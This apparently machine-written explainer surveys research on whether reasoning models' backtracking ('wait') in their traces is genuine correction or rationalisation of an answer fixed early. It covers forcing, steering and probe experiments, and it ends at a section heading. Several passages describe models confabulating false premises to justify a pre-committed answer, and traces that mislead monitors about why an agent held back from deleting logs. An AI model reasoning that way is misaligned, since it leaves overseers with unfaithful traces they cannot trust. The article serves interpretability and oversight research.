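# Backtracking after a committed answer in reasoning models, and whether it is real correction

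## What it means for a reasoning model to commit, backtrack or rationalise

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Its developers train it to write this working, called the reasoning trace, in ordinary prose and symbols between a start-of-thinking marker and an end-of-thinking marker. OpenAI's o1 made this kind of model famous in 2024, but OpenAI kept the traces private. DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read, and much of the research on traces began with it.

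A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" or "actually", and goes over the problem again. Sometimes it ends with a new answer, but more often it keeps the old one. Backtracking is text that reconsiders or retracts an earlier step or answer, whether or not the answer then changes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, compared five smaller models trained on R1's output with five ordinary ones. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences per response (27.6 against 14.4), and a larger share of those sentences were backtracking.

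### How a model writes a trace, and where "wait" comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the question and everything it has written so far. The software draws one token from those probabilities and appends it to the trace, which then becomes part of the input for the next step. Once the trace contains "the answer is 14", every later token depends on those words, and the model can add more text after them but can't erase them.

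In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) annotated 400 of R1's reasoning traces. In a typical trace, R1 restates the problem, works through it in one long pass to an interim answer, and then goes through shorter cycles that open with phrases like "Wait" or "Alternatively". It ends by declaring confidence and giving the final answer. In many of the shorter cycles, R1 re-examines an assumption it has already checked, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination.

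Nobody has to write these patterns into the reward. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model produced 16 complete attempts. A program checked each final answer against the known solution and gave a reward for a right answer and another for using the thinking markers properly. Each attempt $i$ then received a score relative to its group,

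$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. If all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer, those four score about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. Training makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more probable and the text of the rest less so.

When reinforcement learning scores a whole attempt by its final answer, it doesn't test whether each sentence contributed. If two traces end in a right answer, a "wait" that caught a mistake is reinforced as much as a "wait" that did nothing. Training therefore favours whatever text tends to precede right answers.

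During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Over the same run, DeepSeek counted a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The company called this an "aha moment" and presented it as a strategy the model had developed by itself.

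More recent work casts doubt on that reading as a general account. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning was applied directly to a base model that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. The word usually came from training data. In the open model OLMo-3, it went from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during a middle stage of training whose data included reasoning traces, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then multiplied the rate by about two and a half under one recipe and changed it little under another. In one experiment, Kou and colleagues planted the word by fine-tuning, and their own recipe then removed it completely while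 accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, so a model can evidently learn to reason better without it.

The word "wait" is still informative because it appears more often after a mistake, and reinforcement learning widens that difference. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterward, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%.

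### Backtracking, answer change and correction

Suppose the question is how many days a festival lasts if it runs from 3 March to 17 March, both days included. The right answer is 15. An invented trace might go:

> 17 minus 3 is 14, so the answer is 14. Wait, let me check the subtraction. 17 minus 3 is 14, yes. The answer is 14. Actually, the opening day is only an evening, so take one off. The answer is 13. Hmm, the question counts both end days. That makes 14 plus 1. The answer is 15.

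The passage that opens with "Wait" is only backtracking, because the answer stays at 14. The one that opens with "Actually" changes the answer from 14 to 13, but both are wrong. Only "Hmm" leads to a correction, which is a change from a wrong answer to the right one. If the trace had stopped at 13, it would have backtracked twice and changed its answer once, without making a correction.

All of these behaviours appear in real traces. Marjanović and colleagues print one in which R1 works out that a robe needs 3 bolts of fibre, writes "wait", "hold on" and "alternatively", and finishes on 3. In another, R1 reaches the right number of seating plans for a round table, 720, then changes its answer to 240 and later to 480. Backtracking can therefore introduce errors as well as correct them.

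A model can also change its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that compute through a series of internal steps and write no trace. It defines "backtracking" as one answer leading for at least three steps, then another leading for at least three and ending up as the final answer. The final answer was right in 52% of these cases. Writing "wait" in a trace is also called backtracking, but it is a different event.

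The distinction matters because published figures measure different things. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts matches against a fixed list of phrases and warns that this is a surface measure, not a count of real revisions. *First Try Matters* (2025) sorts reflections by their effect on the answer and finds that over 90% leave it unchanged. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of strategy in mid-trace. They found one in about 6.31% of more than a million traces, and it seldom improved accuracy. Their models were small Qwen2.5 and Llama models that they had tuned themselves. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning almost never leads Qwen2.5 models to produce "wait", so the low figure is probably weak evidence about models like R1.

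Automatic labelling adds its own errors. Kou and colleagues had human experts label 60 sentences from before and after reinforcement learning. The rate of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% in the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% in the labels from one of the two language models doing the same job.

Rationalisation is harder to identify than any of these because it is defined by the purpose of the text. It is reasoning written to support an answer that is already fixed, rather than to find one. In the festival trace, "17 minus 3 is 14, yes" could be a check that happened to confirm the answer, or a defence of a number the model was never going to change. The wording is the same in both cases, which is why researchers look inside the model.

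### Activations, probes and steering

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token. Activations carry whatever the model has worked out from the text so far, including things the text does not state, and anyone with a copy of the model can record them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces. These companies also do not release copies of their leading models. Most of the evidence on backtracking therefore comes from open models, which are usually smaller.

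A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built a very simple one for yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activations just before the model began to reason, averaged them over the runs that ended in "yes", averaged them over the runs that ended in "no", and subtracted:

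$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The result, $w$, is a direction in the space of activations. The more closely a new run's activations point along it, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". In long traces, the relevant information may sit at a few scattered tokens, so some probes also learn which tokens to weight. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the answer, but not that the model uses it.

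Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, turning $x$ into $x + \alpha w$, and watches what changes. Venhoff and colleagues computed a direction for backtracking from passages in which models abandoned an approach. Adding it made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Strong steering can break a model, so Cox and colleagues compared their direction with random ones of the same length. Even if the model doesn't break, a direction that makes it write "wait" more often might affect its reasoning or only its choice of words.

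### Three meanings of "committed"

Researchers use "commit" in at least three ways, and some apparent disagreements between them come down to this.

In the textual sense, a model has committed once its trace states an answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) calls such a statement an answer proposal and defines it as a sentence that contains an answer and at which the model could plausibly stop. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" qualifies, but "Maybe the answer is X" and "Let me make sure X is the correct answer" do not. The festival trace has four proposals and three different answers, which is unusual, since most traces propose the same answer repeatedly.

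In another sense, a model has committed once a probe can read its coming answer from its activations, regardless of how far the text has got. Cox and colleagues use "pre-committed answer" for one that is fixed before the reasoning begins. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead track the answer over the course of the trace. On easier questions, they could often read R1's final answer from its activations long before the trace gave any sign of it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that the point when the answer becomes readable in the activations and the point when it shows in the text are less tightly linked in a larger version of R1 than in a smaller one.

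In the remaining sense, a model has committed once its answer is stable, so that cutting the trace any later makes no difference to it. Forced answering tests this by cutting the trace at some point, making the model answer at once, and comparing that answer with the one it would have given with the full trace. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) do this after every sentence and record the model's confidence $p_i$ in the forced answer. They call the sentence with the largest jump in confidence, $p_i - p_{i-1}$, the commitment boundary. In their data, the forced answer stays the same after this boundary, which on average falls nearer the middle of the trace than the end.

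*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition of commitment, which requires the forced answer to be right at the cut and at every later one. By that definition, models commit near the end of the trace. The two papers use different tasks, so the definition may not explain the whole difference in timing. A model that settles firmly on a wrong answer has committed by Scalena and colleagues' definition, but not by the stricter one.

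In the festival trace, the model has committed to 14 by the end of the first sentence if stating an answer is enough, but not if the answer must also stay the same, because the final answer is 15. We don't know what a probe would find at that point. If the activations already pointed to 15, the later "Hmm" passage only reported an answer that was already settled. If they pointed to 14 until the model wrote that the question counts both end days, writing that sentence probably helped change the answer.

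### Does the reconsidering help decide the answer?

When a model reconsiders an answer it has committed to, the central question is whether the reconsidering helps decide the final answer or whether the model would have given the same answer without it.

Whether backtracking is real correction matters to developers and safety researchers who check traces for bad intentions or faulty logic, often by having a second language model read them. Suppose an AI agent writes a plan to delete some logs, then writes "wait, I don't have permission for that", and leaves the logs alone. A reader will naturally credit the second thought with stopping the deletion. If that is right, watching for such passages is a sound way to supervise the agent. If the outcome was already settled, the passage is poor evidence about why the agent held back, and the agent might delete logs in future without any visible deliberation.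 Boppana and colleagues describe the general difficulty in terms of conversation, saying that a monitor is at best a cooperative listener to a reasoning model that is not a cooperative speaker.

There are three main views of backtracking. On the rationalisation view, the model has its answer before it starts reasoning, or very early on, and the trace, including its doubts, serves to justify that answer. On the decoration view, backtracking after the commitment boundary is a stylistic habit that doesn't change the answer. On the correction view, backtracking appears when the model hasn't yet settled on an answer internally, and it helps the model do so. A model could fit one view on easy questions and another on hard ones.

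## How forced-answer and forced-continuation experiments work

A reasoning model continues from whatever text is in its trace, even if someone has cut or edited it. Some experiments cut the trace and make the model answer immediately, some write an answer into the trace and let the model continue, and others prevent the model from ending its trace. A fourth design alters the model's activations just after it states an answer, without changing the text.

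### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

The right answer to the earlier festival question is 15. The model first writes a complete trace. The experimenter then keeps the trace up to, say, "17 minus 3 is 14", adds the end-of-thinking marker and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and lets the model complete the sentence. If the model writes 14, then 14 is the forced answer at that point. Scalena and colleagues repeated the cut after every sentence, which shows when the forced answer stops changing.

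On multiple-choice questions the model doesn't have to write anything. The experimenter reads off the probability $p_y$ that the model gives each option letter $y$ as its next token, and rescales these so that they sum to one:

$$q_y = \frac{p_y}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

The option with the largest $q_y$ is the forced answer, and the size of $q_y$ serves as a measure of confidence.

The same method works for agents that choose actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) forced a choice at 98,310 points in the reasoning behind 1,276 decisions. The preferred action switched six times on average before it settled, and the median decision settled 49% of the way through the trace. In 753 decisions, the trace also contained an explicitly stated choice. The forced choice had nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

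Forced answering can't show backtracking directly, because the trace ends at the cut. Backtracking in the original trace might still appear as a reversal in the series of forced answers, but that signal can be very faint. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) compared ordinary traces with traces written after a prompt that hinted at the answer. Its initial hypothesis was that a model reasoning honestly would revise earlier guesses, so its forced answers would sometimes reverse. A score for these reversals separated the two kinds of trace no better than chance (0.520, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The useful signal was how early the forced answers began to match the final one.

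### When the forced answer is not where the model is heading

A forced answer may not reflect the answer the model has reached so far. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection—Extraction Gap*, tested this by forcing an answer from a partial trace and, separately, letting the model continue freely from the same point eight times. They counted the answer as recoverable once at least six of the eight continuations ended with the right answer, or seven for models with thinking mode off. Across five model configurations and three benchmarks covering mathematics, science and code, 52–88% of the tokens came after that point.

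Forced answers did much worse than free continuations. When Qwen3-32B's thinking-mode traces on 500 mathematics problems were cut after 10% of their length, the answer was recoverable by free continuation on 70% of problems, but the forced answer was right on only 34%. Wang and Zhu say that forcing fails on 42% of the recoverable cases, but their 208 failures are 42% of all 500 problems. Among the roughly 350 recoverable problems, the failure rate is about 60%.

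Two examples show how forced answers can fail. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to 99 − 100, the model reached the correct answer, −50, in all eight free continuations, but its forced answer was 50. Another problem defined $f(x) = 2^x$ and asked for the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$, which is 256. All eight continuations were correct, but the forced answer was 4, which is $f(f(1))$, an intermediate result. Intermediate results made up 30% of the failures, and sign or counting errors made up another 11%. The remaining 59% were outputs of one or two characters.

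The wording of the forcing phrase matters too. In a smaller test with five phrases, the same model's forced accuracy at the 10% cut ranged from 5% to 41%. No phrase closed the gap, which ran from 39 to 94 percentage points across three models. Wang and Zhu relate the gap to a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. Getting the right answer is one such event, so

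$$P_{\text{free}}(\text{right}) - P_{\text{forced}}(\text{right}) \le d_{TV}(P_{\text{free}}, P_{\text{forced}}).$$

A gap of 54 points therefore means that forcing has changed the distribution of answers by at least 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inequality doesn't show the cause, which may be that the phrase disrupts the model or that the model hasn't finished the calculation. The intermediate results suggest the second explanation. Later cuts leave less of the calculation to finish, and the gap shrinks to about 5 points by 70% of the trace.

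The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's subtitle, that models know the answer before they can say it. A free continuation involves a lot of new reasoning. From the 10% cut, Qwen3-32B wrote 2,276 more tokens on average, slightly more than the original trace had left to run. The model could also solve most of these problems from scratch. On the mathematics problems it was able to solve, eight fresh attempts decided by majority vote scored 87.6%, against 89.0% for continuations from the 10% cut. The early part of the trace contributed little there, so a successful continuation mostly shows that the model can solve the problem. On harder science questions, fresh attempts scored 14–20 points lower than Wang and Zhu's early-stopping method, so the partial trace evidently mattered more.

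Forced answers are still informative if researchers check what they measure. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, ran several such checks. For a scripted positive control, they wrote 96 multiple-choice questions that contained no information about the answer, along with artificial traces that named it either immediately or only after 64 tokens. When they cut the traces at 64 tokens, forced accuracy was 100% for the immediate version and 25%, the level of chance, for the delayed one. At 512 tokens, accuracy was 100% for both. The method therefore detects an answer only once it has appeared in the text.

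They also read the answer a second way, closing the cut trace and letting the model write up to 16 tokens instead of using the option probabilities. Their main comparison was between traces that the open gpt-oss models had finished at low or medium effort and high-effort traces cut at the same length. The finished traces were more accurate by 14.5–26.3 points using option probabilities and by 15.5–25.9 points using generated answers, so the result did not depend on how they read the answer. When they replayed completed traces, the forced answer matched the model's original answer in 98.3–100% of cases. Swapping in a trace from a different question lowered accuracy by about 18 points, which shows that the forced answer depends on the reasoning about that question.

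These checks show that forcing recovers an answer already stated or fully worked out in the trace. They provide less evidence about early cuts, where the model still has work to do and where Wang and Zhu found most failures. Carlon and colleagues similarly claim only that their measurements show which answer is available at a cut, not when the model decided on it.

Another difficulty is that a model can keep reasoning after the experimenter closes its trace. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted three open models at points from 10% to 90% of the way through their traces. In one condition, they added only the end-of-thinking marker. After early interruptions on hard problems, the models sometimes wrote answers up to ten times as long as usual that contained the missing reasoning. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage.

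Another condition also included the start of the required answer format, such as the opening of the box that holds a mathematical result. This made answers in mathematics shorter and less accurate. It had little effect in programming, because the models often continued reasoning in code comments. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes gave its answer first and wrote the reasoning afterward. A forced answer may therefore be the result of further reasoning if the model has room to continue, or a number from the middle of a calculation if it doesn't. It helps to report the length of forced answers along with their accuracy.

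### Writing an answer into the trace

In the second design, the experimenter cuts the trace and writes in an answer, but leaves the trace open. In the festival example, they might add "So the answer is 16" and let the model continue. The model may defend 16, move on to the final answer, or write "wait" and recount. The inserted answer can be the model's own forced answer from that point or one the experimenter picked. Some experiments also have a stronger model continue a weaker model's trace.

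This design lets the experimenter control when the model commits to an answer and whether that answer is right, so a right and a wrong answer can be compared at the same point in the same trace. If the model backtracks more after the wrong one, the difference is due to the content of the answer. But the model did not reach that answer by its own reasoning, and it may detect that the text is not its own. Recovery from an inserted error also doesn't show that the model would correct its own mistakes, because the misunderstanding behind a mistake may also affect the check.

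In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used wrong steps instead of wrong answers. They took traces from nine open models, cut each at five points from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered the text in one of seven ways. Some changes were harmful, such as a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact written by another model. The original model then continued its own trace eight times, and they counted a recovery if at least five of the eight ended with the right answer. The models recovered in most cases, larger ones more reliably than smaller ones. Early changes did more harm than late ones.

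That experiment used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so a wrong final answer is easy to attribute to the inserted text. The finding applies only to inserted mistakes on problems the models can solve. It doesn't show how often they correct their own mistakes on problems they find hard.

### Keeping the model from stopping

In the third design, when the model is about to write the end-of-thinking marker, the software blocks it and usually adds "Wait" in its place, so the model has to continue. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced this in *s1* as budget forcing, a term that also covers ending the trace once it reaches a token limit. They made their model, s1-32B, by training an ordinary Qwen model on just 1,000 reasoning traces.

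In their example, the question is how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". The model counts two and generates the stop marker. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, goes through the letters again, finds three, and writes that its first answer came from reading too quickly. Budget forcing raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The gains were 0.4 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 3 points on 198 graduate-level science questions. Results levelled off after the marker had been blocked six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

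*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two versions of the procedure. In the first, the experimenter adds "Wait" a fixed number of times. In the second, they keep adding it until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens, then let it end. The second version may stop the model mid-calculation, so it has the same problems as forced answering.

Budget forcing adds "Wait" when the model is ready to answer, so it directly tests whether further reasoning helps. Because the experimenter wrote that first "Wait", it is a poor test of whether the model would have doubted itself. A fair count of backtracking should exclude that word and consider only what the model writes next. Accuracy also shows only the net effect, so a gain of two problems could mean two wrong answers corrected and no right answers changed to wrong ones, or ten corrected and eight changed to wrong ones.

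The text that the experimenter inserts at the stopping point also matters. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, added a new token to the vocabulary of three small models distilled from R1. They trained only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when the model reads it. The embedding started as a copy of the one for "Wait", and reinforcement learning adjusted it so that the continuations ended in right answers more often. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they report a gain of 4.2 points from the learned token and 1.3 from "Wait". The learned token gave no gain where "Wait" gave none. An explicit instruction to critique the previous step and try again did slightly worse on GSM8K than no forcing in two of the three models.

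Part of the apparent gain came from formatting. The training also rewarded the model for putting its answer in a box, and a simple grading program marks an unboxed answer as wrong. Ringel and colleagues had a second language model judge any answer the program could not read. This reversed the measured effect of "Wait" on GSM8K for their smallest model, with up to three forced continuations. "Wait" lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 62.9% when only the program graded the answers, but raised it from 78.1% to 80.1% when the second model was added.

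### Changing activations at the commitment

The fourth design applies steering just after the model has stated an answer. Cheng and colleagues do this in three open reasoning models. Each trace offers several chances to steer because the models stated an answer five to nine times on average before they stopped, although in 84–89% of traces it was the same answer every time.

Since the words before the intervention stay the same, this design can show that something in the activations affects whether the model backtracks, but not what the direction represents. Cheng and colleagues derived one direction from the confidence that models reported in words, and it changed how often they backtracked after a proposal. A second direction, derived from the difference between backtracking and stopping, also changed how often the models backtracked, but it could not change the confidence they reported.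 A direction can evidently control backtracking without controlling everything that normally accompanies it. The experimenter can determine whether the extra backtracking improves any answers only by following each trace to its end.

### What to count

The *backtracking rate* is the share of commitments after which the model reconsiders. The *answer-change rate* is the share of commitments after which the model's final answer differs from the committed one, including changes from one wrong answer to another. The *correction rate* is the share of wrong commitments that end in the right answer, and the *damage rate* is the share of right commitments that end in a wrong one. Damage also happens without forcing. Wang and Zhu describe 29 problems on which Qwen3-8B first reached the right answer but finished with a wrong one.

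*Discrimination* compares backtracking after wrong and right answers. If $b_W$ is the backtracking rate after wrong forced answers and $b_R$ the rate after right ones, then

$$D = b_W - b_R.$$

Discrimination is near zero for a model that outputs "wait" out of habit, however often it does so, and positive for a model that can detect when its answer is wrong.

Comparing final answers is fairly simple, but backtracking is harder to count. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to count it. The model's instructions define backtracking as revising or abandoning an earlier step, but the signs they list include single words such as "But", "However" and "Hmm". Carlon and colleagues compared counts of such words with a language model's annotations of 204 excerpts and found a weak correlation of 0.32.

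### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an experimenter forces a model to give 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and lets it continue from each. The model backtracks after 40 of the wrong answers and corrects 24 of them. It backtracks after 30 of the right answers and changes 9 of them to wrong answers. All the other answers stay the same.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
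|---|---|---|
| Backtracking rate after wrong answers | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Backtracking rate after right answers | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Backtracking rate overall | 70 / 200 | 35% |
| Discrimination | 40% − 30% | 10 points |
| Answer-change rate | (24 + 9) / 200 | 16.5% |
| Correction rate | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| Damage rate | 9 / 100 | 9% |

Continuing raises the number of right answers from 100 to 115, so it helps on this set. The evidence that the model notices its mistakes is much weaker, because with 100 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for discrimination is about −3 to +23 points, which includes zero.

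The corrections don't show whether the model can detect its errors either, because a model can correct many answers just by trying again. Suppose a model has no information about whether its answer is right, and whenever it backtracks it solves the problem afresh with a 60% chance of success. It would then correct 24 of the 40 wrong answers it reconsidered and replace 12 of the 30 right ones with wrong answers, which is close to the 24 and nine in the example.

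The benefit of continuing also depends on how many of the committed answers were right. The experimenter chose an even split between right and wrong, but a good model on ordinary questions might commit to the right answer 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 commitments, the same rates would then correct 24 wrong answers and change 81 right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of 57 right answers. At these rates, continuing helps only if fewer than about 73% of the committed answers are right.

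Question difficulty can also distort the comparison. If the forced answers came from the model itself, the wrong ones probably belong to harder questions, and a model may backtrack more on hard questions whether or not its answer is right. Inserting a right answer and a wrong answer at the same point in separate copies of each trace removes the difference in difficulty.

### Why forcing needs a baseline

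These rates need a comparison to show what forcing did. The simplest is an unforced baseline, in which the model continues from the same cut with nothing inserted. Suppose that, on the 100 questions in the invented example where the forced answer was wrong, the model ends with the right answer 70 times without forcing and 24 times with it. Forcing then reduces the number of right answers by 46, and the 24 "corrections" may be cases in which the model returned to an answer it would have reached anyway. Wang and Zhu's results make this a realistic worry for early cuts.

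A correction rate can shrink considerably once a baseline is subtracted. Carlon and colleagues took Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them after 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, and let the model continue reasoning at length. Between 26.5% and 38.2% of the continuations ended in the right answer. When they forced an immediate answer at the same cuts, 20.0–30.1% were already right, so the further reasoning added only about 5 to 10 points. Between 37% and 51% of the continuations ended in the original wrong answer. Because they had selected traces that ended in a wrong answer, some new continuations would also be right by chance.

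An unforced baseline doesn't account for the disturbance of inserting text. To measure that, the experimenter needs a sham insertion of similar length and style, at the same place, that adds no new answer. It might repeat a result already in the trace. If the model in the invented example also backtracks after 30% of sham insertions, its 30% rate after right answers is probably just a reaction to the interruption. If it backtracks after only 10% of them, then even a right answer causes some extra backtracking, perhaps because it appears before the working that supports it.

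Even harmless edits to a trace can have large effects on what the model writes next. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the trace up to the cut and checked 100 of the paraphrases by hand to confirm that they kept the meaning. Reasoning models continuing from the paraphrases expressed less doubt, wrote shorter traces and got fewer answers right. Inserting irrelevant material, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, could instead make traces more than 200% longer. A change in backtracking after a forced answer may therefore come from the style of the inserted sentence, or from inserting any text at all.

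The right sham control depends on the design. For budget forcing, it could be a neutral continuation such as "Next", which doesn't suggest a problem the way "Wait" does. For steering, it is a random direction like those Cox and colleagues used, added at the same token as the real steering direction.

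## The view that the model rationalises an answer it already holds

A model that can already answer a question correctly 95% of the time gains little by working the answer out again. Cox and colleagues base their general case for rationalisation on this. They argue that because computation at answering time is limited, training should encourage a confident model to write less reasoning and to discount reasoning that contradicts the answer it already has.

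A small calculation shows when the second habit pays. Take a yes-or-no question on which the early answer is right with probability $p$ and the written derivation is right with probability $r$, with independent errors. When the two disagree, exactly one is right, and the probability that it is the early answer is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}.$$

When the early answer and the derivation disagree, the early answer is more likely to be right whenever $p > r$. If $p$ is 0.95 and $r$ is 0.85, the early answer is right in 77% of disagreements, so a model that keeps it and writes a justification for it will score better than one that follows the derivation. In the other 23%, the model argues for a wrong answer even though its own working was correct.

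By the same formula, the argument is weaker for hard problems. On a hard problem $p$ might be 0.3 and $r$ 0.8, and the early answer would then be right in only about 10% of disagreements. So rationalisation should occur mainly on questions the model could answer without reasoning. The argument also implies that confident models should write short traces, but reasoning models often write at length on easy questions. This may be because a reward that scores only the final answer and the format, like DeepSeek's for R1-Zero, does not penalise extra text.

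### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

To find out whether models hold an answer this early, Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are ordinary chat models that reason step by step because the prompt asks them to. All four tasks had yes-or-no answers: spotting anachronisms, checking whether a statement follows from a few premises, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

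Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at that final colon, before the model had written anything. For each layer $\ell$, Cox and colleagues used 500 training questions to compute their direction $w^{(\ell)}$, the "yes" average minus the "no" average. They then scored each new question $j$ by the cosine of the angle between its activations and that direction,

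$$s_j^{(\ell)} = \cos\left(x_j^{(\ell)}, w^{(\ell)}\right).$$

The model answered A or B, and the experimenters randomised which letter meant "yes", so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" run. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also compared accuracy with and without reasoning, and replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis or with a version that implied the wrong answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

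| Task | Probe AUC | Mean accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

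The probe is nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning adds almost nothing, and weakest on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues conclude that on logical deduction the models compute the answer while they write, as the limited-compute argument would predict. But the results fit that argument only loosely, because reasoning helps about as much on the sports task as on logical deduction, and the sports probes are much better. Within logical deduction the pattern even reverses, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the most readable early answer (0.88).

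It is also unclear what the probe detects. Cox and colleagues checked which words each probe direction makes more likely when fed directly into the model's output stage. They found general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, more often than answer labels. The probe may therefore detect a first impression of the question that usually agrees with the final answer. Cox and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that an impression strong enough to predict the answer deserves the name "pre-committed answer".

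### Steering toward the wrong answer

A readable early answer might still have no effect on the final one. To test this, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it toward the wrong answer by adding a multiple of $w$ at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they steered with random directions of the same length at right angles to $w$.

The probe direction changed answers more often than random directions did for every model and task. Strong random steering also changed many answers, at rates that levelled off near 50%, as guessing would on a yes-or-no question. The gap was widest in the two largest models because random steering changed their answers less often than it changed the small models' answers, while the probe direction worked about equally well on all five.

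Cox and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, judge the reasoning behind the changed answers. It decided whether any stated premise was false and whether the conclusion followed from the premises, which gives four categories:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

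In one example of confabulation, a model judges whether a sentence about Lionel Messi is plausible. Without steering, it states a true premise and answers correctly. When steered toward "yes", it writes "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concludes that the sentence is plausible. In an example of non-entailment, from a puzzle about fruit prices, the steered model writes that limes are the cheapest and then calls that same statement implausible.

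Confabulation and non-entailment both support the rationalisation view. Confabulation suggests that the model's reasoning still works but serves a fixed conclusion, because a model whose reasoning had broken down would be unlikely to produce exactly the false premise that its new answer needs. Non-entailment suggests that the early answer can influence the final one without going through the text.

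Confabulation and non-entailment both have other explanations. In confabulation, steering may have changed what the model wrote about Messi, and the model may then have reasoned normally from that false premise. Cox and colleagues reply that this can't be the general explanation, because in non-entailment the written premises stay correct and only the answer changes. But they steered at every token, including those in the answer, so steering may have directly caused the model to write "yes" or "no". They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer. Until someone tests this, non-entailment is weak evidence that the model was already committed to an answer, and ordinary reasoning from a false premise explains confabulation nearly as well as commitment does.

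The labels are also noisy. When the judge classified 200 of the traces a second time, it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases, compared with about 41% expected by chance. This consistency doesn't show that the labels were correct. On the first pass, the judge labelled the reasoning behind 108 of the 200 changed answers as hallucination (both false and illogical), 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. Of the 37 labels that changed on the second pass, 24 moved from confabulation or non-entailment to hallucination.

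### How firmly the model holds its early answer

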